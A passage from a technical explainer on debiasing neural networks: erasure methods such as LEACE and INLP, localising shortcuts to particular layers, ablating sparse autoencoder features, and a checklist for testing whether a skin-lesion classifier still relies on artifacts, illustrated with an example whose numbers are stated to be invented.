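Editing only the affected images avoided a loss of 5 to 14 points on clean ones. The sensitivity is the same for both versions of P-ClArC because TCAV uses only images with the artifact, which both versions edit in the same way. When every test image contained the artifact, the reactive version reached 60%, 92% and 76%. The microscope circle therefore still caused a loss of 27 points, compared with 5 for each of the other two artifacts.

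The RR-ClArC results again show that a single measure is not enough. The network's remaining sensitivity to the microscope circle was 0.00, but 42% of the relevance still fell on the circle. For the timestamp, P-ClArC had the lower relevance (18% against 34%) but the higher sensitivity (0.11 against 0.07).

### What linear erasure guarantees

Projecting out one direction may not stop a linear probe from finding the artifact along another. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method by Ravfogel and colleagues from 2020, repeats the projection:

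1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the layer.
2. Remove the direction of its weights from the activations.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until it performs no better than guessing.

INLP often needs several rounds because each classifier finds a filter. In the example with *p* and *q*, removing the filter left 62% of the patch's effect, which the next classifier could find. Each round deletes another dimension, along with anything else the layer stores there. Kumar and colleagues' experiments showed that these losses can add up until the main classifier fails at its task.

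LEACE, a later method by Belrose and colleagues, needs only one step. Let δ be the average activation with the feature minus the average without it, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a feature that is either present or absent, and an invertible Σ, LEACE computes

*a*′ = *a* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The vector δ is the pattern, and Σ⁻¹δ is the kind of filter that linear regression finds. LEACE uses the filter to estimate how much of the feature each image contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern. Afterwards, images with and without the feature have the same average activation. LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations of any linear edit that achieves this.

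If the average activations are the same for both labels, a linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, can do no better than a probe that ignores the activations. Suppose a probe gives each image a score. Replacing each score with the average score for images with the same label cannot increase the average loss, because a convex loss at the average score is never higher than the average of the losses at the individual scores. Since the probe is linear and the two labels have equal average activations, the replacement scores are all the same, and a probe that ignores the activations can produce them.

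This guarantee covers one layer, linear predictors and data like those used to compute the averages. It also limits the loss rather than the accuracy. Suppose a unit is 0 in images without a patch, and in images with a patch it is +1 in 90% and −9 in the other 10%. Its average is 0 with or without a patch, but the rule "patch if above 0.5" is right 95% of the time when half the images have patches.

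The guarantee also does not mean that the network has stopped using the patch. Suppose the two-unit network has been successfully debiased, so its score is *a*. If half the images have patches, and *a* and *b* agree in 90% of images, LEACE changes (*a*, *b*) into (*a* − 0.8*b*, 0). No linear probe with a convex loss can then detect patches in this layer, but pasting a patch onto any lesion lowers the score by 1.6, whereas it had no effect before the erasure.

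The correlation in the data causes this. If *a* and *b* are independent, LEACE produces (*a*, 0), which leaves *a* intact. Researchers should therefore fit erasers, as well as probes, on images in which the artifact is independent of the diagnosis.

### Erasing a feature that the task needs

Erasure can also damage a network when the estimated direction is perfect, because some features that researchers call spurious are part of the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two cases using causal probabilities:

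- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, since changing the name doesn't change the sentiment. Word overlap in natural-language inference has high necessity but low sufficiency. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence breaks the implication. Overlap alone is not enough for implication, as the earlier example of the judge and the lawyer showed.

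Joshi and colleagues tested irrelevant and necessary features in the language model RoBERTa-large. To create an irrelevant feature, they added two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples in MultiNLI and gave 90% of these the label "neutral". Their necessary features were word overlap and negation. Removing an irrelevant feature from the representation debiased the model effectively, but removing a necessary one, such as word overlap, significantly reduced performance on the task.

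Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiased language models encode word overlap more strongly. A successful probe for overlap is not by itself a sign that debiasing failed, because a model has to compare the words of the two sentences to handle overlap correctly. A skin-lesion classifier, by contrast, does not need information about whether an image contains a patch. If erasing the patch feature from the network reduces accuracy on images without patches, the edit has probably also removed information about the lesion.

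### How later layers recover an erased feature

The next layer of a network usually applies a nonlinear function, which can use information that a linear eraser leaves behind. Suppose one unit is 2 with a patch and 0 without. A second unit is +1 if the patch is to the right of the lesion, −1 if it is to the left, and 0 if there is no patch. If patches are equally common on both sides, the second unit averages 0 with or without a patch. LEACE therefore deletes the first unit and leaves the second unchanged. As in the earlier example of two matching units, rectified units in the next layer can then detect the patch, here by computing the second unit's absolute value.

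Later layers can also use a feature that is correlated with the artifact. Suppose most patches come from one clinic whose photographs have a pink tint. If a researcher finds the patch direction by pasting patches onto images at random, removing that direction will leave the tint untouched. The tint still predicts both patches and benign lesions in the original images, so the later layers can learn to use it in place of the patch during fine-tuning. Pasting in a patch would no longer change the output, but the network would still be using a shortcut that favours images from that clinic. If the researcher found the direction from the original images instead, removing it would take out some of the tint, but also some of the information about the diagnosis.

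The network's architecture may also let erased information return. A vision transformer stores a separate activation vector for each square of the image. Erasing the patch from the vector that feeds the classifier does little if a later layer can copy the information back from the other vectors. The edit has to cover all the vectors and may have to be repeated after each layer, which increases the risk of damage.

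### Retraining blocks on clean or skewed data

An edit at one layer would be most useful if the shortcut arose in one place. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether it does. They divided networks into six blocks, numbered 0 to 5, and trained some blocks on clean data and the rest on skewed data, in which a spurious feature predicted the class in almost every image. They used four architectures (VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and the transformer DeiT-Ti) and three kinds of spurious feature: a handwritten digit in the corner of a small photograph, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA.

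The procedure trains two copies of a network side by side, one entirely on clean data. At each step, the second copy updates its chosen blocks on skewed versions of the same images and takes its other blocks from the clean copy. All blocks therefore train on the same number of images and can adapt to one another during training. A reverse version starts from a network trained on skewed data.

Two quantities describe the role of a set of blocks:

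- Spurious feature encoding is the fall in error, relative to a fully skewed network, when those blocks learn from clean data and the others from skewed data.
- Core feature forgetting is the rise in error, relative to a fully clean network, when those blocks learn from skewed data and the others from clean data.

Both use the error on a clean test set, as a share of the difference between the fully skewed and fully clean networks. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the reported averages correspond to roughly these error rates:

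| Blocks trained on skewed data | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Last layer only | 2.1% |
| Last two blocks | 7.8% |
| First four blocks | 2.9% |
| First five blocks | 7.5% |
| All | 18.2% |

Training on skewed data did little harm when it affected only the last layer or only the first four blocks. Most of the damage appeared when it affected both the features and the layers that used them. Training only the last layer on clean data recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy, and training the block before it on clean data as well recovered about 95%. This helps to explain why last-layer retraining works so well on Waterbirds, although here the layers learned together instead of one after the other.

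No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any architecture. The closest was block 3 of ConvNeXt-T in the experiment with corner digits, where training that block alone on clean data removed 76% of the extra error. In ResNet-18, doing the same with block 4 removed 66%, lowering the error from 25.3% to about 11.4%. The contributions of single blocks often add up to more than 100%, because several blocks can each interrupt the same shortcut. Training a single block on skewed data never caused more than 10% of the extra error in this experiment.

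Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deeper layers mostly forget core ones. In the networks trained with the AdamW optimiser on the strongest correlations, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting and, in most of them, almost none of the encoding. But much of the encoding took place in blocks 3 and 4, so "shallow" needs some qualification. The last layer's share of forgetting is defined as the share of accuracy that returns when only that layer is trained on clean data, so it would be the same if the layer had kept the core features but given the spurious ones too much weight.

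Networks encoded different spurious features in different layers. In DeiT-Ti, blocks 1 and 2 together accounted for 80% of the encoding of corner digits, while block 4 alone accounted for 59% of the encoding of gender. Across the experiments, the dataset explained 46% of the variation in encoding location, and the architecture explained 26%. A layer that works for removing a patch from one network may therefore be a poor choice for another artifact or architecture.

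These results suggest that an edit at one well-chosen layer can remove much of a shortcut but is unlikely to remove all of it. Even a perfect edit leaves the last layer with weights learned from skewed data. Refitting that layer on balanced data after the edit would address this. Tsoy and Konstantinov's measurements helped predict which blocks benefited from a different learning rate or from freezing, and their regressions explained 32% to 54% of the variation. For changes in weight decay, which discourages large weights, the regressions explained only 5% to 7%.

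### Ablating sparse features

A concept direction requires examples of a known artifact. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the activations themselves, and people work out afterwards what each one represents. One version computes

*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*)) and *x̂* = *W*_dec*z* + *b*.

Here *x* is an activation vector, *W*_enc and *W*_dec are weight matrices, and TopK keeps the *k* largest entries of *z* and sets the rest to zero. Training makes *x̂* as close as possible to *x*. Each entry *zᵢ* is called a feature, and its direction *dᵢ* is the matching column of *W*_dec. To ablate feature *i*, a researcher replaces *zᵢ* with a typical value *mᵢ*, which changes the activations to *x* − (*zᵢ* − *mᵢ*)*dᵢ*. As with reactive P-ClArC, the edit is small when *zᵢ* is already close to *mᵢ*.

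Much of this work began with language models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends it to every layer of three vision transformers, and people labelled about 6,600 features for the study. The paper then looks for circuits, which are sets of features in successive layers that together support a prediction. It starts with the last-layer features that matter most for the predicted class, then works backwards, keeping the features in each earlier layer that most affect those already chosen. It estimates these effects from gradients instead of ablating every feature.

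To check the circuits, the researchers replaced the chosen features with their median values in 1,500 ImageNet images and measured how much the class score fell relative to the average score over all classes. They also ablated the circuit's features in one layer at a time and measured the drop in activation of the circuit's features in later layers. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, with randomly chosen circuits for comparison.

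| Network | Score lost: circuit | Score lost: random | Later activation lost: circuit | Later activation lost: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 99.6% | 78.1% | 54.5% | 35.6% |
| DINOv2 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| CLIP | 99.7% | 84.4% | 53.8% | 31.1% |

Ablating the circuits removed almost all of the class score, but so did many of the random ablations. A large fall in the output is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the right features, unless ablating random features causes a much smaller fall. The effect on later layers distinguishes circuit ablation from random ablation more clearly. But the later features kept almost half of their activation after the researchers ablated the circuit's features in an earlier layer, so those later features must also have received information from outside the circuit.

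These circuits supported entire predictions, so they included whatever core features the networks used. The paper also uses its method to debias ImageNet classifiers, with a person choosing which spurious features to edit. In a skin-lesion network, ablating one patch feature could miss others that respond to different colours or positions. The researchers also accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance in a layer unexplained, and ablating a feature leaves any trace of the patch in that remainder untouched.

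## Checks before trusting a debiasing method

A patch that stays decodable does no harm as long as the classifier doesn't use it and nobody changes the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues relied on this when they retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network. The retrained network depended less on image backgrounds and lost little accuracy on the original photographs.

Spurious information that remains in the layers becomes a risk when someone fine-tunes the network, fits a new classifier to its layers or reuses it for another task. It can also affect predictions on new images while the weights stay fixed. If two units that respond to patches cancel each other's effect on the score for round patches, a square patch that activates only one of them will change the score.

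### Shortcuts that return after further training

In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained ResNet18 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature, and debiased them in several ways. One method, Just Train Twice, repeats the training with more weight on the images the network first misclassified. Another, GroupDRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. They also combined existing methods with their own penalty, BFR, which increases with the distance between the average activations of men and women in the same hair-colour class.

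They then exposed each network to the original biased data again in two tests. In the first, they froze the layers and fitted a new final classifier. In the second, they continued ordinary training of the whole network for 30 passes through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Method | After debiasing | New classifier, layers frozen | Whole network trained further |
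|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% |
| Last-layer retraining with BFR | 81.9% | 44.4% | 63.5% |
| GroupDRO with BFR | 88.0% | 64.1% | 44.4% |

Without BFR, all the debiased networks in the table fell back to about the level of the network without debiasing, even GroupDRO, which trains every layer. The layers still encoded hair colour well enough for new classifiers fitted to group-balanced data to reach roughly 79% to 84%.

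The test with frozen layers is more informative because a new classifier can only use what the layers already encode. Further training on biased data would probably teach the shortcut even to a network that had never learned it, and the experiment has no such network for comparison. However, class imbalance may explain part of the drop with frozen layers. Blond people are a minority in CelebA, so a classifier fitted without correcting for this may miss blond men partly because it misses blond people in general.

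BFR helped GroupDRO resist a new classifier but not further training, and the reverse happened with last-layer retraining. The 63.5% figure has a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs, so a single run could account for much of it. Probe accuracy would not have predicted which network resisted the new classifier. A probe decoded gender with 67.5% accuracy from the network trained with BFR and last-layer retraining and 72.2% from the one trained with BFR and GroupDRO, yet the GroupDRO network did much better with the new classifier.

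Removing a feature can also have drawbacks. BFR lowered a probe's accuracy for heavy make-up from 86.5% to 76.7% in the network without other debiasing. When Deng and colleagues reused the frozen layers to detect smiles, BFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 79.6% for GroupDRO but lowered it for three other methods.

Debiasing removes spurious features from the layers of some language models but not others. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad and colleagues trained a model to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap in accuracy between women and men. Training on equal numbers of men and women per occupation lowered this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but refitting the classifier on the original data brought it back to 0.70.

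Debiasing lasted better when the task was to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Removing names from the training data and adding gender-swapped copies of sentences reduced the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.4 points, and refitting the classifier raised it only to 2.9.

Fine-tuning all the layers gives mixed results too. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) debiased language models with three methods, then fine-tuned two of the models on three tasks, measuring gender bias every 500 steps. Bias rose during fine-tuning on every task. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) found that debiasing could partly survive. It trained a hate-speech detector with a penalty on the importance of words for groups, such as "muslim", then discarded the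 detector's classifier and fine-tuned the rest of the network without the penalty.

Jin and colleagues measured bias by adding up how far the false-alarm rate for each of these words was from the overall rate. After fine-tuning on new examples from the same source, the total was 10.0 for networks whose earlier training included the penalty and 17.7 for those trained without it. Applying the penalty directly to the new examples gave 4.8. On a different source, the totals were 12.2 with the earlier penalty and 14.0 without it. That difference could be due to chance, since the standard deviation for the penalised networks was 3.3.

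Jin and colleagues tested one model on six datasets, four of which concern biases other than gender stereotypes. Kaneko and colleagues wrongly criticise them for using only two datasets, both about gender stereotypes. The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues debiased during training on a task close to the later one, while Kaneko and colleagues debiased general language models on news text. On the gender task where Jin and colleagues tested transfer, their debiased model was more biased than one fine-tuned directly on the task (9.3 against 8.0 points).

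Fine-tuning data can matter more than earlier debiasing. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in a fine-tuned language model's bias to its fine-tuning data. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) finds that a pretrained image network is more likely to pass on its bias when the fine-tuning set is small, and that changing the correlation in that set can correct that bias.

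### The procedure

The checks compare the debiased network with three others of the same architecture. The original is the network before debiasing. The reference is trained on images with patches pasted at random beside both kinds of lesion, so that patches do not predict the diagnosis. The third is an untrained network. Pass marks depend on judgement, so a team should set them before seeing any results. The team should also train several reference networks to see how much each measure varies by chance.

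| Step | Comparison | Pass criterion | False result it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State which meaning of removal the team claims, and for what use | Original, for which the claim should be false | The claim names the artifact, the layer if relevant, and the use | A clean map presented as proof that a layer has lost the feature |
| 2. Run paired and inverted tests | Reference | Adding the artifact changes accuracy in each class by less than a set margin | Good accuracy on artifact-free images that hides a shortcut |
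| 3. Map the score of every class on images with the artifact | Reference | The artifact's share of attribution is within the range of the reference networks | Dependence that has moved to another class's score |
| 4. Measure unit-mask overlap in early, middle and late layers | Reference, and the same masks moved to random places | No more high-scoring units than with the moved masks | A large mask that makes ordinary units look like artifact detectors |
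| 5. Probe every layer | Reference and untrained network | The artifact is no easier to decode than in the reference | A probe that relies on the diagnosis or on its own power |
| 6. Shift activations along the direction the probe data give | Original, and random directions | The output changes no more than with random shifts, though the same test changes the original's output | A decodable feature mistaken for a used one, or a badly fitted direction mistaken for no effect |
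| 7. Refit the classifier on correlated data and repeat step 2 | Original and reference, both refitted the same way | The artifact has no more effect than in the refitted reference | Debiasing that exists only in the final classifier |

A team that claims only that the output ignores the patch does not have to pass steps 4, 5 and 7. It should still run them, because the results determine how others can safely use the network.

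### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has debiased a ResNet18 skin-lesion classifier with a penalty on input gradients. It wants to use the network unchanged, while a second hospital wants to refit the final classifier on its own images. The first hospital's team therefore claims both that the network's output does not depend on coloured patches and that a new classifier trained on the same layers will not learn to use them.

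| Measure | Original | Debiased | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions detected, without → with a patch | 80% → 31% | 82% → 80% | 83% → 82% |
| Benign lesions recognised, without → with a patch | 85% → 98% | 84% → 85% | 84% → 84% |
| Accuracy on an inverted test set | 58% | 82% | 83% |
| Attribution on the patch, benign score / malignant score | 30% / 28% | 7% / 8% | 7% / 7% |
| Units in the last convolutional layer with overlap above 0.5 | 90 | 70 | 25 |
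| Patch probe accuracy on that layer | 97% | 95% | 71% |
| Malignant lesions detected after a shift along the patch direction | 35% | 81% | 82% |
| Malignant lesions with a patch detected after refitting | 33% | 44% | 70% |

For the paired test, the team pastes patches beside 1,000 malignant lesions. The debiased network then misses 50 lesions it had diagnosed correctly and correctly diagnoses 30 it had missed, a net loss of 2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, which is within the team's 5-point margin. Pasting ordinary skin instead of patches causes a 1-point loss, so part of the loss probably comes from the editing. On the inverted test, the debiased network's accuracy is (80 + 84)/2 = 82%.

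The team computes maps with Integrated Gradients and LRP instead of input gradients, which training directly minimised. All the images contain patches, as the test requires. Both scores fall within the reference networks' range of 5% to 9%.

In the overlap test, however, 70 units score above 0.5 with the real masks, compared with only 3 when the team moves the masks to random places. A claim that no unit responds to patches would therefore be wrong.

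The probe uses images of both kinds of lesion, with a patch pasted beside a random half of them, so guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy is 95%, against 71% for the reference and 66% for the untrained network, so the patch is still decodable. The chance level is higher than 50% when one answer is more common. In one of Deng and colleagues' networks, a probe for gender reached 61.4%, but about 61% of CelebA's test portraits show women, so always answering "woman" would have done about as well.

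Next, the team fits a patch direction in each network, takes images of malignant lesions without patches, and shifts their activations along that direction by the average amount that a patch causes. In the original network, detection falls from 80% to 35%, close to the 31% with real patches, so the method works there. In the debiased network, detection falls only from 82% to 81%, as it does for random shifts of the same length. The probe classifies 93% of the shifted activations as coming from images with a patch, so the shift did imitate a patch, but the classifier evidently does not use that information.

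The team records whether each change is positive or negative, separately for each class. Deng and colleagues instead report the absolute difference between groups when they remove a gender direction. The difference is 55.5 points for Just Train Twice, but this figure does not show whether the removed component helped or hurt a group.

Finally, the team freezes the layers and refits the classifier on the original, biased ISIC images. The new classifier detects 44% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 70% for the reference. The first hospital can use the network as it is. The second should fit its classifier on balanced data and repeat the paired test, or ask for a network with debiased earlier layers. If the second hospital plans to fine-tune every layer, the team should also run the test that way, though even the reference will probably learn the shortcut from biased data.

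### Combinations of results

In the table below, a "high" probe result means that the patch is easier to decode than in the reference.

| Adding a patch | Map | Probe | Shift along direction | New classifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Clean | High | No effect | Shortcut returns | The patch is decodable but unused. Safe with a fixed classifier, risky for reuse. |
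| No effect | Clean | Like reference | No effect | No shortcut | The best result available, for this artifact and these data. |
| Changes output | Clean | High | Changes output | Shortcut returns | The network uses the patch and the map misses it. |
| No effect | Marked | Any | No effect | Any | The patch is probably bright, sharp-edged or unfamiliar. Compare with the reference's map. |
| Changes output | Any | Like reference | No effect | Any | The probe missed a nonlinear code, or the effect bypasses the layer. Try other layers and probes. |
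| No effect | Clean | High | Changes output | Any | The direction probably includes core features. Refit it on pasted patches. |
| No effect | Clean | Like reference | No effect | Shortcut returns | The patch signal may be too small for the probe. Rescale the activations and probe again. |

When results conflict, the paired test should determine whether the network is considered safe to use now, and the refitted classifier should determine whether it is considered safe to reuse. The other measurements help locate the problem.

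### Artifacts without a mask

Some artifacts occupy a definite region but have no masks. Pahde and colleagues describe a way to find and outline these in medical images. A researcher fits a concept direction *h* from a few known examples and ranks the other images by *h*·*a*, where *a* is an image's activation vector. People inspect the highest-scoring images and correct the labels, and the researcher refits *h*. An attribution map of *h*·*a* then shows roughly where the artifact is, and a threshold turns the map into a mask. Making the masks with a different network from the one under test is safer, because a direction that misses part of the artifact would produce masks that miss the same part.

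A researcher can skip steps 3 and 4 for artifacts that aren't confined to one region of the image, such as a shift in colour or brightness from a particular scanner. For the paired test, the researcher applies the shift to the whole image. Gender in a portrait is harder to change without changing other things, so the evidence has to come mainly from probes, interventions, refitted classifiers and comparisons between groups.

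### Features nobody has named

Several recent methods search for spurious features without being told what to look for. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, start from a network's mistakes. Their method works on one class at a time:

1. Cut the images that the network assigns to the class into small patches, and factor their activations into about ten directions, called concepts.
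2. For each misclassified image, move the activations one step in the direction that reduces the error.
3. Record which concepts the step switches on or off.

A spurious concept should appear when the step corrects a missed member of the class and disappear when it corrects a false positive. The score is the average of the net rates at which these two changes occur. If the step adds a water background to 80% of missed waterbirds and removes it from 50% of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the score is (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. The researchers treat scores above 0.55 as suspect. Suppressing the highest-ranked concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without retraining.

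On CelebA, the suspect concepts correlated only slightly more with gender than the others did (0.16 against 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The method also depends on misclassified images that contain the spurious feature. ISIC has no malignant lesions with coloured patches, so no false alarm for "benign" can contain one. The second rate for a pure patch concept would be zero at best, and its score could not exceed 0.5, so with the usual threshold the method would miss the patches, which are the best-known artifact in the archive.

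*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) describes an older search that does not depend on mistakes. They split each ImageNet class score into components and asked a person to mark those that consistently showed something other than the object. They found 322 spurious features in 233 classes, such as bird feeders for "hummingbird". They then tested some of these features with photographs that contained only the feature, and several networks still predicted the class. This search depends on a person recognising the feature. Pahde and colleagues also warn that unsupervised decompositions may contain no direction for a given artifact.

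*ShortcutProbe* (2025) learns to detect shortcuts in a network's representations from a separate set of images, then retrains the network to ignore them. Its results depend on how diverse those images are, and a shortcut that never varies among them would be hard to detect. For language models, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that its method identifies spurious correlations with less error as they get stronger, so weak shortcuts are the hardest to identify.

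Another option is to weaken units that respond little to images the user has checked, without identifying what those units detect. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) multiplies each unit's activation by *c* = *m*/(*m* + λ), where *m* is the unit's average squared activation on the checked images. With λ = 0.1, a unit with *m* = 1 keeps 91% of its activation, while one with *m* = 0.01 keeps 9%. This suppresses features missing from the checked images, which could include a rare sign of melanoma as well as an artifact.

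Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, instead split the weight changes from fine-tuning into components and discard the smallest. On a collection of online comments, this reduced the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The method doesn't require labels for the shortcut, but measuring the gap does, so nobody can use the gap to confirm that an unidentified shortcut is gone. The method also doesn't remove shortcuts learned in pretraining.

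Naming every known shortcut may still not be enough, because a network can switch from one shortcut to another. Ravichander and colleagues found this in BERT, and *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that it also happens when researchers debias a frozen network's representations, even if they supply the correct names. A team should therefore search for shortcuts again in the debiased network, including with images from the hospital or camera where it will be used.
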